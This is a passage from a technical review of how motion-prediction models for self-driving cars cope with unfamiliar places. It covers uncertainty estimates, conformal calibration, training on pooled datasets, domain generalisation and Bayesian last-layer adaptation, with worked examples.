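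The INTERACTION test set is a less artificial option, with about 35% of its cases having maps and traffic conditions absent from training. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* (2024) uses this split to compare the entropy of its model's forecasts on familiar and unfamiliar scenes. This tests whether entropy can detect unfamiliar scenes, but doesn't by itself show whether forecasts with higher entropy have larger errors.

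Dropout gives mixed results. In Shao and colleagues' tests, it raised the error on the Tianjin data to 0.48 m, higher than that of any of the five single networks, and its uncertainty ranked errors less well than the ensemble's. Distelzweig and colleagues also find that, on unaltered data, the uncertainty from separately trained networks tracks errors better than dropout's. But on damaged inputs, dropout did better relative to single networks for two of their three predictors. They recommend combining different architectures, which beat single networks more consistently than either option.

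### Probabilities that match events

AUC and retention curves depend only on the order of the scores, so these results don't show whether a predictor's probabilities are accurate in a new place. Checking that requires a separate test, as temperature scaling of the crossing predictors showed.

Negative log-likelihood partly checks a predictor's uncertainty. On Shifts, HiVT*'s score rises from −20.4 on matched scenes to −16.4 on shifted ones, so the probability density it places on the true path typically falls by a factor of about 50, or roughly 15% per step over the path's 25 time steps. But the score can worsen because the predicted paths are less accurate or because the model's stated spread is too narrow for them, and only the second is a calibration problem.

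Newer evidence on path probabilities comes from *ControlledShifts*, a benchmark that Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues published in August 2026. They call the measurement of robustness "an ad hoc exercise" and propose a set of standard splits within Waymo. For one split, they hold out the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, meaning those that human annotators judged irrelevant to the recording vehicle's behaviour, and then remove these road users from the held-out scenes. This should not affect the vehicle's future path, yet the minFDE of four transformer predictors rises by 21% to 27%.

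Some of that rise comes from harder scenes. A baseline that takes neither the map nor other road users as input can't detect the removal, but its error still rises by 12%.

The table shows each model's average probability penalty (brier-minFDE minus minFDE).

| Model | Validation scenes | Held-out scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SceneTransformer | 0.453 | 0.570 |
| Wayformer | 0.475 | 0.542 |
| MTR | 0.516 | 0.625 |
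| AutoBot | 0.694 | 0.694 |

With a random split, none of these penalties changes by more than 0.01. Under the shift, three of the models give their closest path less probability. AutoBot's penalty is what it would get by treating all six paths as equally likely, so its probabilities had no advantage over an even split for the shift to remove. A higher penalty could come from a model that spread its probabilities more evenly because the scene was unfamiliar, or from one that confidently chose the wrong path, so it doesn't prove miscalibration. Apart from this probability term, Navarro and colleagues' robustness scores don't reward a model for flagging the scenes it gets wrong.

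### Adjusting the region after each outcome

Conformal prediction calibrates any forecast by turning it into a region that should contain the true position a chosen share of the time, even if the model's own probabilities are wrong.

Suppose a developer wants 90% coverage and has 19 test cases that the model didn't train on. She measures the endpoint error in each, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 18th, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 3.0 m, she draws a circle of radius 3.0 m around each new forecast endpoint. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list, so the true endpoint falls within the circle at least 90% of the time.

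That argument holds only if the new case comes from the same distribution as the 19 test cases. In another city, where errors tend to be larger, the same circle might contain the true endpoint only 75% of the time.

An online version corrects the radius as outcomes arrive:

new radius = old radius + η(m − α)

α is the acceptable miss rate, m is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5 metres, a miss widens the circle by 0.45 metres and a hit narrows it by 0.05 metres.

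| Radius (m) | Actual error (m) | Outcome | Next radius (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.00 | 2.1 | Hit | 2.95 |
| 2.95 | 4.2 | Miss | 3.40 |
| 3.40 | 3.9 | Miss | 3.85 |
| 3.85 | 3.0 | Hit | 3.80 |

Nine hits cancel one miss, so the radius settles where about one forecast in ten misses. Adding up the updates over T forecasts shows how quickly this happens:

miss rate = α + (final radius − initial radius) / (ηT)

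If the radius has to grow by 4 m in a new city, the miss rate over the first 200 forecasts is 0.1 + 4/100, or 14%. Over 2,000 forecasts it is 10.4%. This holds for any sequence of errors, as long as the radius stays within bounds. The radius does stay within bounds if errors have a maximum, because a circle with a radius larger than that maximum always contains the true position and therefore shrinks.

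This controls only the long-run average. The circles could contain 90% of endpoints overall, including almost all of those for cars that drive straight, but miss most of those for cars that turn. One improvement is to combine the method with a signal that ranks errors. The developer divides each actual error by the error the signal predicted and applies the method to these ratios. If the method sets the ratio at 1.5, a forecast with a predicted error of 1 m gets a circle with a radius of 1.5 m, and one with a predicted error of 4 m gets a radius of 6 m. The update corrects the overall scale, while the signal determines which forecasts get larger circles.

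Wider uncertainty circles don't improve the forecast. They can also make a planner so cautious that the car barely moves, which only a closed-loop test would show.

### When the scene looks familiar but people behave differently

Ensembles, feature density, error regression and Gaussian-process layers all compute their uncertainty signal from the inputs, which are the map and the motion so far. They can respond to new scenes, but not to new behaviour in scenes that look the same. If each scene is equally common in the source and target datasets, any signal computed from the inputs has the same distribution in both, so its AUC for telling the datasets apart is exactly 50%.

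In the Pittsburgh left-turn example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the turning driver goes ahead of oncoming traffic 10% of the time in Boston and 60% in Pittsburgh. Five networks trained in Boston will all learn the 10% rate. In Pittsburgh, their predictions agree, the encodings lie in a dense region, and the error network predicts errors as small as those in its Boston training data. Yet the average log loss, −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, rises from 0.47 bits to 2.05 bits.

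Shao and colleagues' results show a milder form of this limit even without a change of location. How sharply the road user accelerates over the next 3 s is the feature that best explains their model's error, while current speed best explains its entropy. The model can observe the speed when it makes the forecast, but the acceleration hasn't happened yet.

In practice, a change in driving habits seldom leaves the predictor's inputs unchanged. Drivers with different habits often also approach a junction at a different speed or leave a different gap, and a few seconds of history may show this. Input-based signals can then detect some changes in behaviour indirectly. It is hard to judge from Shifts how much they detect, because its data is split by place and precipitation. *Forecasting the Past* is better suited to that question because it separates the two kinds of shift.

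Comparing past forecasts with what road users then did can reveal unseen changes in behaviour. In the invented example, the Boston model expects the turning driver to go first about once in ten encounters. If the driver goes first in six out of ten, ten encounters are enough to show that something is wrong, because the chance of six or more under the Boston habit is about 1 in 7,000. The conformal update uses the same information, so a radius that keeps growing is also a warning, even when every scene looks familiar.

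This check takes time. A 5 s forecast can't be fully scored until 5 s later, when a car at 50 km/h has travelled about 70 m. Scoring only the first second of each forecast gives an earlier but weaker indication, since a wrong guess about who will yield may not show in the motion until later. A single car could take hours to collect ten comparable left turns, although a fleet could pool them. The check also can't catch the first driver who behaves unexpectedly, because there is nothing to compare yet.

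One large error is also ambiguous, because the driver may be unusual or the tracking may have failed. Averaging over many road users rules out an unusual driver but not faulty tracking. Comparing the errors with feature-density scores narrows the cause further. High errors with high scores suggest that the scenes are new. If the scores are normal, the likely causes of high errors are local behaviour or faulty tracking.

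## Training on many datasets before deployment

A warning that a forecast may be wrong doesn't correct it. One remedy is to train the predictor on data from many places before deployment, so that nobody has to change it in the field. If the training data already covers left-hand traffic, roundabouts and dense city junctions, fewer places should differ much from it. The evidence for this approach depends heavily on whether the training data included the test location.

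### Pooling three driving datasets

Feng and colleagues trained their three predictors on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo separately, and also on all three datasets combined, about 2 million vehicle trajectories. Each cell below gives two brier-minFDE values, first for the model trained only on the dataset being tested, then for the model trained on all three.

| Model | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
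| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTR | 2.86 → 2.27 | 2.08 → 1.99 | 2.13 → 2.13 |
| Wayformer | 3.06 → 2.32 | 2.38 → 2.12 | 2.10 → 2.09 |
| AutoBot | 3.36 → 3.07 | 2.51 → 2.54 | 2.47 → 2.47 |

Pooled training helps most on nuScenes, the smallest dataset. It cuts MTR's error there by 21%, enough to put the pooled model first among public methods on the nuScenes leaderboard when the team submitted it. Accuracy on Waymo does not change, which makes sense because Waymo supplies 89% of the pool and already covers most of what nuScenes contains. Westny and colleagues' divergence measure reflects this overlap. It is 358 when Waymo is used to approximate nuScenes and 36,602 when nuScenes is used to approximate Waymo.

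AutoBot benefits least. Feng and colleagues attribute this to its size, since 1.5 million parameters may be too few to take full advantage of the additional data. But Wayformer has about a quarter as many parameters as MTR and gains more, so size explains at most part of the difference.

Researchers can also choose how much each dataset contributes to the pool. Westny and colleagues trained one network on 24 datasets and weighted each sample in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of its dataset, to keep the large datasets from dominating. The same rule would raise nuScenes' share of the three-dataset pool from 1.6% to 9% and lower Waymo's from 89% to 69%. This might further improve accuracy on the smaller datasets, but possibly reduce it on Waymo.

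AutoBot's gains are more even across datasets when the pool is smaller. Training on a pool of 30,000 samples from each of the three datasets reduces its error on every test set by 3% to 4%, compared with training on that dataset's 30,000 samples alone. Adding simulated traffic to nuScenes didn't help AutoBot, whose error was 3.56 with the simulated data and 3.55 without it.

### Turns improve more than the hardest paths

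Feng and colleagues also broke down MTR's nuScenes results by manoeuvre.

| Manoeuvre | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| Straight, drifting left | 4.26 | 3.06 |
| Straight, drifting right | 4.85 | 3.13 |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 |
| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 |

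The error falls by 42% on left turns but only 10% on straight driving, which nuScenes already covers well. Stationary cars are a slight exception to the improvement claimed in the paper's text for every manoeuvre. The U-turn figures look impressive but probably come from very few cases, because U-turns are rare in all three datasets.

Pooling datasets barely reduces error on the hardest paths, where difficulty is measured by how far a simple filter's extrapolation ends from the true endpoint. When that distance is under 30 m, pooling lowers the error from 2.73 to 2.23. Between 30 and 50 m, the error falls from 4.52 to 2.97, and beyond 50 m it falls only from 4.25 to 4.20. Feng and colleagues attribute the large gain in the middle group to the many cases of that difficulty in the pool. If they are right, pooling helps mainly with situations that are common in the added datasets, and rare manoeuvres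 remain hard. The hardest group may also be small, since the nuScenes-trained model has a lower error on it than on the middle group.

### The pool includes the target

All these test sets come from the same sources as the training data. The experiment therefore shows that data from elsewhere can improve a model that already has local data, but not how well the pooled model would perform in a place missing from its training data.

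A proper test would train MTR on Argoverse 2 and Waymo and leave out nuScenes. MTR scores 3.10 on nuScenes when trained on Waymo alone and 2.27 when trained on the full pool, so the result would probably lie between those two. A model trained only on nuScenes scores 2.86, which is also in that range, so it is unclear whether training on Argoverse 2 and Waymo would beat training on nuScenes itself.

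For a developer who has target data, pooling compares well with training on one dataset after another. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 Waymo samples, then continued its training on Argoverse 2. Its error fell by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but rose by 0.52 on Waymo, where the loss of accuracy is an example of catastrophic forgetting. Applied to the scores in their equal-sample experiment, these changes would give errors of about 3.12 on Argoverse 2 and 3.74 on Waymo, compared with 2.80 and 3.13 for the small pooled model. When the training order is reversed, the retrained model slightly beats the pooled one on Waymo but does much worse on Argoverse 2.

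Pooling has a different weakness when drivers in two cities behave differently in scenes that look the same. In the invented left-turn example, the turning driver goes first 10% of the time in Boston and 60% in Pittsburgh. If the inputs don't reveal the city, a model trained on equal numbers of turns from both will predict a 35% chance that the turning driver goes first. The table shows the average log loss in bits and adds an invented third city where the turning driver goes first 90% of the time.

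| Test city | Model that knows the local rate | Pooled model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston (10%) | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Pittsburgh (60%) | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| Third city (90%) | 0.47 | 1.43 |

The pooled model does much better in Pittsburgh than a model trained on Boston, which has a loss of 2.05 bits there, but it does worse than a local model everywhere. More turns from Boston and Pittsburgh would not change these numbers. If the pooled model had an input that identified the city, it would match the local models in the first two rows but not in the third.

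### Practising transfer during training

Domain generalisation trains a model for places outside the training data by using information about where each sample came from, which ordinary pooling ignores. *AdapTraj* (2023) defines the aim as learning, from K source domains, a predictor with the lowest possible error on an unseen target domain. A domain might be a city, a junction or a whole dataset. The main attraction of domain generalisation, as Zhang (2024) notes in *Exploring rounD Dataset for Domain Generalization in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, is that it needs no data from the new place.

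*MetaTra* (2024) does this through meta-learning. Other work uses meta-learning to prepare a model for later updates, but here all the updates happen in training and the deployed model stays fixed. Suppose the ETH scene is the real target and the other four ETH/UCY scenes are available for training. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Choose three of the four scenes as the meta-train set and the fourth as the meta-test set.
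2. Compute the loss L_S on the meta-train scenes and take a trial step from the current parameters θ: θ′ = θ − λ∇L_S(θ).
3. Compute the loss of the trial parameters on the meta-test scene, L_T(θ′).
4. Return to θ and make the real update from both losses: θ ← θ − [λ_S∇L_S(θ) + λ_T∇L_T(θ′)].
5. Repeat with different scenes in the two roles.

For a small trial step, the loss in step 3 is approximately

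L_T(θ′) ≈ L_T(θ) − λ ∇L_S(θ) · ∇L_T(θ)

The last term is the dot product of the two gradients. If they are (2, 1) and (2, −1), the dot product is 3, and a trial step with λ = 0.1 lowers the meta-test loss by about 0.3. If they are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the dot product is −3, and the same step raises the loss by about 0.3. Training therefore favours parameters for which learning from some scenes also helps in another. For example, it might favour learning how people avoid each other over learning the typical pace in three scenes.

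MetaTra adds two refinements. It runs four tasks in sequence along each of four parallel paths, then moves the original parameters towards the average of the four results. This makes training less dependent on any one split of the scenes. It also mixes random features drawn from the meta-train scenes into the meta-test scene's features to make them more varied.

On ETH/UCY, each of the five scenes is the unseen target in turn. The errors below are for the best of 20 predicted paths, averaged over the scenes.

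| Training | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.236 | 0.458 |
| With the trial step | 0.226 | 0.453 |
| With repeated and parallel tasks as well | 0.209 | 0.412 |
| With feature mixing as well | 0.203 | 0.403 |

The full method reduces minADE by 14%, but the trial step alone accounts for only 4%, less than the 8.8% stated in the paper's text. The largest gain comes from averaging over repeated and parallel tasks. No version uses this averaging without the meta-train and meta-test split, so it might have helped just as much in ordinary training.

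The procedure also works with other predictors. It lowers the average minADE of AgentFormer, an established pedestrian model, from 0.23 m to 0.21 m, and its minADE on the ETH scene from 0.45 m to 0.36 m. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, with all types of road user included, it reduces PECNet's error from 14.18 to 10.97 pixels. On recordings of NBA basketball games, where each home team counts as a domain, the error of MetaTra's own predictor falls from 0.87 m to 0.82 m over 4 s.

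The improvements are consistent, but none of the three datasets comes from a self-driving car. A new ETH/UCY scene or basketball team is also a smaller change than a new city with different sensors. Zhao and colleagues' tests give another reason for caution, because good scores on held-out ETH/UCY scenes did not always carry over to the Stanford data.

### Making roads look alike

For vehicles, Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenet-Based Domain Normalization*, remove some of the differences between roads before training by using Frenet coordinates, which describe a car by its distance along a lane and its offset from the lane's centre. Suppose a car drives along the centre of a lane at 10 m/s for 2 s. In ordinary coordinates, it ends at (20, 0) on a straight road and at about (16.8, 9.2) on a bend with a 20 m radius. In Frenet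 coordinates it ends at (20, 0) on both, so the model doesn't have to learn each curve separately.

Ye and colleagues divide a dataset into seen and unseen domains. They take both the training and the validation data from the seen domains, so they can't tune the model to the domains used for the final test. This is stricter than the UniTraj pool. A change of coordinates can remove only differences in road shape, not differences in who yields at a junction or how fast people drive. It also needs a reliable lane map.

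A large number of domains can also make a test look harder than it is. The rounD drone dataset has 23 recordings, but Zhang counts only four roundabouts, two of which have the same layout at a different scale and rotation. A model tested on a held-out recording may therefore have trained on the same roundabout. *CILF* (2023), a framework that tries to learn causes of motion that hold across domains, separates three levels of difficulty: new data from the same kind of road, a different kind of road, and a different dataset. For the last, it trains on INTERACTION and tests on NGSIM, a set of US traffic recordings.

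### Very large training sets

Companies that operate fleets can train on far more data than any public pool contains. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, more than 300 times the roughly 1,340 hours in UniTraj. They trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, and described the loss as

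L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. With ten times as much computing, the best choice is to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. As the loss fell, so did forecast errors and failures in simulated driving.

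This is good evidence that more data and computing improve forecasts of the kind of traffic in the training set. It doesn't show how well the forecasts would work in a new city, because Baniodeh and colleagues didn't hold one out for testing. The equation describes performance on a fixed mix of traffic, and a different mix could have a different loss even with unlimited training data. The gains also flatten at the largest amounts of computing. The team mainly suspects the limited dataset, overlapping examples and basic input features, and also suggests studying the mix of places and scenarios.

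The paper's "zero-shot" result is for a different kind of transfer. The team trained models only on the paths of other road users and tested them on the Waymo car itself. Every 10 miles of data on other road users was worth 2 to 3 miles of data on the car's own driving. This could make data collection cheaper, but the same vehicles recorded all the data.

For pedestrian prediction, *OmniTraj* (Gao, Luan and colleagues, 2025) assembled 859 hours of human motion from 12 datasets, including Waymo, nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and basketball games. The model was pre-trained on ten of them and tested on the other two, the pedestrian benchmark Trajnet++ and the Stanford data. The scores are ADE, presumably in metres, with no training on the target dataset.

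| Model | Trajnet++ | Stanford Drone Dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Transmotion, an earlier pre-trained model | 3.40 | 3.58 |
| OmniTraj, pre-trained on paths only | 1.57 | 1.91 |
| OmniTraj, pre-trained on paths, body poses and boxes | 1.01 | 0.93 |

The best version of OmniTraj has 70% and 74% lower error than the earlier model, Multi-Transmotion. Much of this reduction may come from how OmniTraj handles timing rather than from training on more places. OmniTraj receives the frame rate as an input, while Multi-Transmotion assumes a fixed one. The frame rate matters because a step of 0.5 m between frames means 0.5 m/s at one frame per second but 2.5 m/s at five. Gao and colleagues isolated this effect on basketball data by training at 5 and 2.5 frames per second and testing at 1. Supplying the frame rate cut minADE from 1.87 to 1.18.

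The comparison on the two held-out datasets shows progress over earlier pre-training, but it includes neither a constant-velocity rule nor a model fully trained on the target dataset, so it doesn't show how much accuracy models still lose in a new place.

### The case for leaving the model fixed

A fixed model is easier to check than one that changes during use. A developer can test one version thoroughly, install it in every car and reproduce a failure later by running the same input. Faulty tracking can spoil a forecast, but it can't alter the model used for later forecasts. Computation in the car needn't be an obstacle. Westny and colleagues warn that very large models may be too slow for a car, but Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best motion model for a given amount of training computation is about 50 times smaller than the best language model.

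Collecting the data is the main expense. Westny and colleagues argue against pooling everything available, because irrelevant or poor recordings can make a model worse. Their divergence measure could help choose which datasets to include, since its rank correlation with forecast error was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for a simple comparison of average speeds. But they trained the measure's network on all 24 datasets, so the measure is untested on datasets the network hasn't learned from. They also tested only one source dataset at a time, and the best individual sources may not make the best combination.

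Wang and colleagues describe any dataset, however large, as a narrow snapshot of real behaviour. They propose a cycle in which cars flag unfamiliar cases and developers add them to the next training set. This can eventually correct a fixed model, but only through a new release, which needs its own validation. Until then, a model that mispredicts left turns in Pittsburgh will keep making the same mistake, however many of those turns the car records.

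## A meta-learned last layer that updates with each observation

In 2022, Ivanovic and colleagues proposed a predictor that learns from the road users around it while it runs. Each time a road user moves, the method compares the new position with its prediction and adjusts the weights of the network's last layer, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. It calculates the adjustment with the formula of a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an object from noisy measurements. The network also makes these updates during training, so it can learn features and starting weights that suit them.

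### Bayesian regression on learned features

The method builds on ALPaCA, an algorithm for robots that have to learn from few examples, which Harrison, Sharma and Pavone introduced in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression* (2018). ALPaCA treats the last layer of a neural network as a linear regression:

y = Φ(x)w + ε

Here x is the input, and Φ(x) holds the features that the rest of the network computes from it. The last-layer weights w turn those features into the output y, and ε is Gaussian noise. ALPaCA uses a Gaussian distribution over these weights, with mean w̄ and covariance S, instead of the single fixed value per weight in an ordinary network. The covariance describes how uncertain each weight is and which weights tend to vary together.

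Because y is linear in w and both the weights and the noise are Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives the exact new distribution over w after each observation. ALPaCA therefore doesn't need a learning rate or a number of steps, which a developer would have to choose for gradient descent and which, if chosen poorly, can make the model overfit to a handful of examples. The features stay fixed during use.

The covariance between weights lets an observation of one situation improve predictions in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one weight sets a driver's pace on straight roads and another sets it in turns. Both start at 1.0 with a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.8, and the noise variance is 0.25. If the driver then travels along a straight road at a pace of 0.2, the straight-road weight falls to 0.60 and the turning weight falls to 0.68, even though the car has not yet turned.

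Harrison and colleagues' simplest test shows the same effect. They trained ALPaCA on sine curves of varying height and phase, then gave it points from a new curve. ALPaCA estimated nearly the whole curve well from one point, and after five points almost no uncertainty remained.

### The predict and correct steps

ALPaCA assumes that the right weights stay the same throughout. Ivanovic and colleagues use a later version in which they can drift. At each time step, the filter first predicts how the weights will have changed:

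- w̄ ← Aw̄ + b
- S ← ASAᵀ + Σν

A and b describe any expected change in the weights. In practice A is the identity matrix, which leaves the weights unchanged. Σν is the drift variance, and adding it at every step slightly increases the uncertainty in the weight estimates.

The filter then corrects the weights once it sees the outcome y:

- e = y − Φw̄, the prediction error
- P = ΦSΦᵀ + Σε, the variance of the prediction
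- K = SΦᵀP⁻¹, the gain, which sets how far the error moves the weights
- w̄ ← w̄ + Ke
- S ← S − KΦS

P is the sum of the epistemic uncertainty about the weights, ΦSΦᵀ, and the aleatoric noise variance, Σε. The gain is larger when more of this uncertainty is epistemic.

An invented example with a single weight, w, illustrates the update. The only feature always equals 1, so w is the distance in metres that the predictor expects a slow car to cover between frames. It starts with a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25, there is no drift, and the car covers 0.2 m each time. With a noise variance of 0.25, P is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the gain is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The error is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the mean falls by 0.4 to 0.60.

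| Observations of 0.2 m | Mean, noise variance 0.25 | Variance of w | Mean, noise variance 1.0 | Variance of w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.84 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.083 | 0.73 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.063 | 0.66 | 0.143 |

With a noise variance of 1.0, the first observation moves the mean only to 0.84. If a car's next move is hard to predict, a surprising one is weak evidence that the weights are wrong. Ivanovic and colleagues' network therefore estimates the noise separately for each situation. A driver's unexpected hesitation at a junction, where the network estimates high noise, should change the weights less than an equally large prediction error on an open road.

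### When the filter is too confident

The update for S doesn't contain the error e. Three observations of 0.2 m reduce the variance to 0.063, and so would observations of 0.2, 3.0 and −1.5 m. The filter's estimated uncertainty about its weights therefore falls even when its features can't describe the observed behaviour. The noise estimate may rise with erratic motion, but only if the network learned in training to treat such motion as noise. Harrison and colleagues list the assumption of Gaussian noise and the need to know the noise level in advance among ALPaCA's main limitations.

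The formula also assumes that noise is independent from frame to frame, but tracking errors often persist. Three consecutive frames with the same error contain only as much information as one, so the variance should be 0.125 instead of 0.063.

Drift keeps the filter's variance from shrinking so far that new observations barely change its estimate. Without drift, the gain after 99 observations is 0.01. If the car in the example then sped up to cover 1.0 m per frame, the next update would move the mean by less than a centimetre. With a drift variance of 0.01 per frame, the gain never falls below about 0.18, so old observations gradually lose their influence.

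Gradual forgetting is less suitable for sudden changes, such as when a driver stops cruising and starts looking for a parking space. In *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (2019), Harrison, Sharma and colleagues handle such changes by running several versions of ALPaCA side by side. Each version assumes that the current behaviour began a different number of steps ago and ignores all earlier data. The method averages their predictions, giving more weight to versions that predicted recent observations well. After a sudden change, the versions that use only the most recent data soon receive most of the weight. Ivanovic and colleagues use only gradual forgetting.

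### Why training includes the updates

Ivanovic and colleagues run the Bayesian last layer's updates during training, rather than attaching the layer to a network that has already been trained. The network predicts the next step of a recorded trajectory, updates w using the actual outcome, and predicts again. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of each outcome under the prediction made just before it. Training backpropagates this loss through the whole chain of updates to adjust the features and noise levels. This is meta-learning because the loss is lower for parameters that help the model learn from each trajectory.

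Suppose that people's average paces differ with a variance of 0.25, and that each person's pace also varies from step to step with a variance of 0.25. One model treats the total variance of 0.5 as noise and has no uncertainty about w. Another divides it correctly, with 0.25 for w and 0.25 for noise. Both models predict the first step equally well. By the second step, the correct model has updated its estimate of w for this person, so its prediction variance falls to 0.375 and its average loss is 0.14 lower than the other model's. On the third step the difference is 0.20. A training procedure that scores only first predictions therefore gives both models the same score, while one that also runs the updates and scores later predictions favours the correct division.

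The sine-curve experiment included a version of ALPaCA without this kind of training. Its uncertainty also shrank as points arrived, but its predictions were wrong.

The method is limited by the variation in its training data. Ivanovic and colleagues train on one dataset at a time, so the model learns to adapt to differences between people in the same recordings. A new city may differ in other ways or by a larger amount. If everyone in the source data moved at nearly the same pace, training might set the initial variance of w to 0.01 instead of 0.25. In the worked example with a noise variance of 0.25, three observations of 0.2 m would then lower the mean only from 1.0 to 0.91. Training on several cities would let the model learn to adapt to differences between cities too. Ivanovic and colleagues expect performance to improve steadily with more varied training data, but they tested only transfers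 from a single source.

Harrison and colleagues also tested ALPaCA on human driving. Nineteen pairs of people swapped lanes in a simulator without talking, over 1,105 trials. ALPaCA predicted both cars' positions and velocities 0.1 s ahead, and its accuracy improved steadily as it saw more of each trial. It improved more slowly than on simulated machines, possibly because a driver often has two likely next moves, staying in lane or changing lanes, which a single Gaussian fits poorly. MAML, a meta-learning method that adapts all of a network's weights by gradient descent, improved quickly on the driving task before levelling off. On the simulated machines, it had done much worse than ALPaCA when given few observations. Harrison and colleagues trained on 1,000 driving trials and tested on 100, so many of the test drivers may also have appeared in training.

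### From one step to a full forecast

Ivanovic and colleagues put the adaptive layer into Trajectron++, an established predictor with a recurrent decoder, which produces a path one step at a time. The original model uses a set of discrete hidden variables to represent different possible manoeuvres. The adaptive version removes them and produces each possible path as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the current distribution over w.
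2. Use the weights to compute a distribution over the road user's next action, such as its velocity, and draw one action.
3. Apply a simple motion model to get the next position.
4. Feed that position back into the decoder, which computes new features and a new noise level.
5. Let the weights drift slightly and repeat from step 2 until the end of the forecast.

Each next action comes from a single Gaussian, but the complete paths can still split into distinct groups because a small random move to one side can lead the decoder to predict more motion that way. To train on whole forecasts, Ivanovic and colleagues place a Gaussian around each sampled position and average these Gaussians to estimate the probability of the true position. The Gaussians widen as the forecast gets longer, to reflect accumulated noise.

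The filter learns only from the first step of each forecast because the exact update requires a single Gaussian. Ivanovic and colleagues accept that this limits how accurate the method could become in theory, but it lets the model learn after one frame instead of waiting for the whole forecast period to end.

Learning from one-step errors should correct predictions of speed and acceleration sooner than predictions that depend on local customs, such as who yields at a junction, because those customs may not show in the motion until later.

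### Learning about one driver or a whole place

During online use, each road user has a separate copy of the last layer, which learns only from that road user's motion. One car's odd behaviour therefore doesn't affect the forecast for another, but what the model learns about one driver doesn't improve its forecast for the next either. If a Pittsburgh driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic, the update changes the forecast for that driver after the turn has begun. For the next driver at the junction, the last layer starts with the weights from training.

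Offline updates can teach the model about a place. The developer takes a small set of recordings from the target, applies the same formula to data from many road users and uses the resulting weights as the starting point for every road user. The two approaches can also be combined, so that offline updates set the starting weights for a city and online updates adjust them for each driver.

The last layer can only recombine features that the network already has. If the network never learned a feature that distinguishes a tuk-tuk from a car, changing the last layer's weights cannot make it distinguish them. Ivanovic and colleagues therefore add gradient-based fine-tuning in the offline setting. In all their experiments, the combined method switches to gradient descent after 100 last-layer updates. Gradient descent can make larger changes to the model but needs more data.

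### Most of the pedestrian advantage was there before the updates

In the 20-pair ETH/UCY test, the adaptive model's average ADE is 0.59 m, which is 0.37 m lower than T-GNN's. With updates switched off, the model averages 0.63 m, so the updates account for only 0.04 m of the difference.

In this test, the model could update only on the eight frames of history in each sample, without any other data from the target scene. The small gain was also uneven, as the FDE results averaged by training scene show.

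| Trained on | FDE with updates off (m) | FDE with updates on (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETH | 1.37 | 1.02 |
| Hotel | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Univ | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Zara1 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Zara2 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| All 20 pairs | 1.28 | 1.22 |

The whole improvement in average FDE comes from the four pairs with ETH as the source. Across the other 16, the average is 1.26 m without updates and 1.27 m with them. A model trained on ETH's fast walkers probably predicts too fast a pace elsewhere, and updates from a few frames are enough to correct this. But a model trained on Hotel's slow walkers did not improve with the updates, so a mismatch in pace can't be the whole explanation.

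It's also unclear how much of the 0.63 m score comes from meta-learning. Ivanovic and colleagues describe the version without updates as having no "adaptive training", which could mean that its updates were off during training too. Some or all of its lead could then come from Trajectron++, from its motion model or from the new training loss. Testing the original Trajectron++ on all 20 pairs would help settle this, but the comparison doesn't include it.

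The constant-velocity rule, which needs no training, has a lower average ADE (0.52 m) than the adaptive model, although the test splits may differ. The adaptive model's lead over other neural networks therefore mostly shows how badly those networks transferred.

Ivanovic and colleagues define ADE as the error of the predicted path and report best-of-several errors under a different name. If the 20-pair table follows that definition, their model was scored more strictly than the baselines, whose errors are based on only the best of 20 paths.

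### More time to learn, from Zara1 to Hotel

The updates help more when the model observes a pedestrian for longer. Ivanovic and colleagues trained the model on Zara1 and updated it online in Hotel as it observed more of each person's path. The median reduction in ADE exceeded 90%, close to that of an oracle Trajectron++ model trained on Hotel. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network achieved a reduction of about 40% in the same time. Fine-tuning only the last layer by gradient descent barely changed the forecasts.

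The comparison with last-layer fine-tuning is more informative because both methods adapt the same layer of the same model. It suggests that the exact update improves the model much more after a few observations than small gradient steps do. However, the fine-tuning runs began with a learning rate a tenth of that used in training. Developers often do this to avoid damaging a trained model when they have plenty of data, but it slows learning from a few frames. Testing several learning rates would show how much of the difference comes from this setting.

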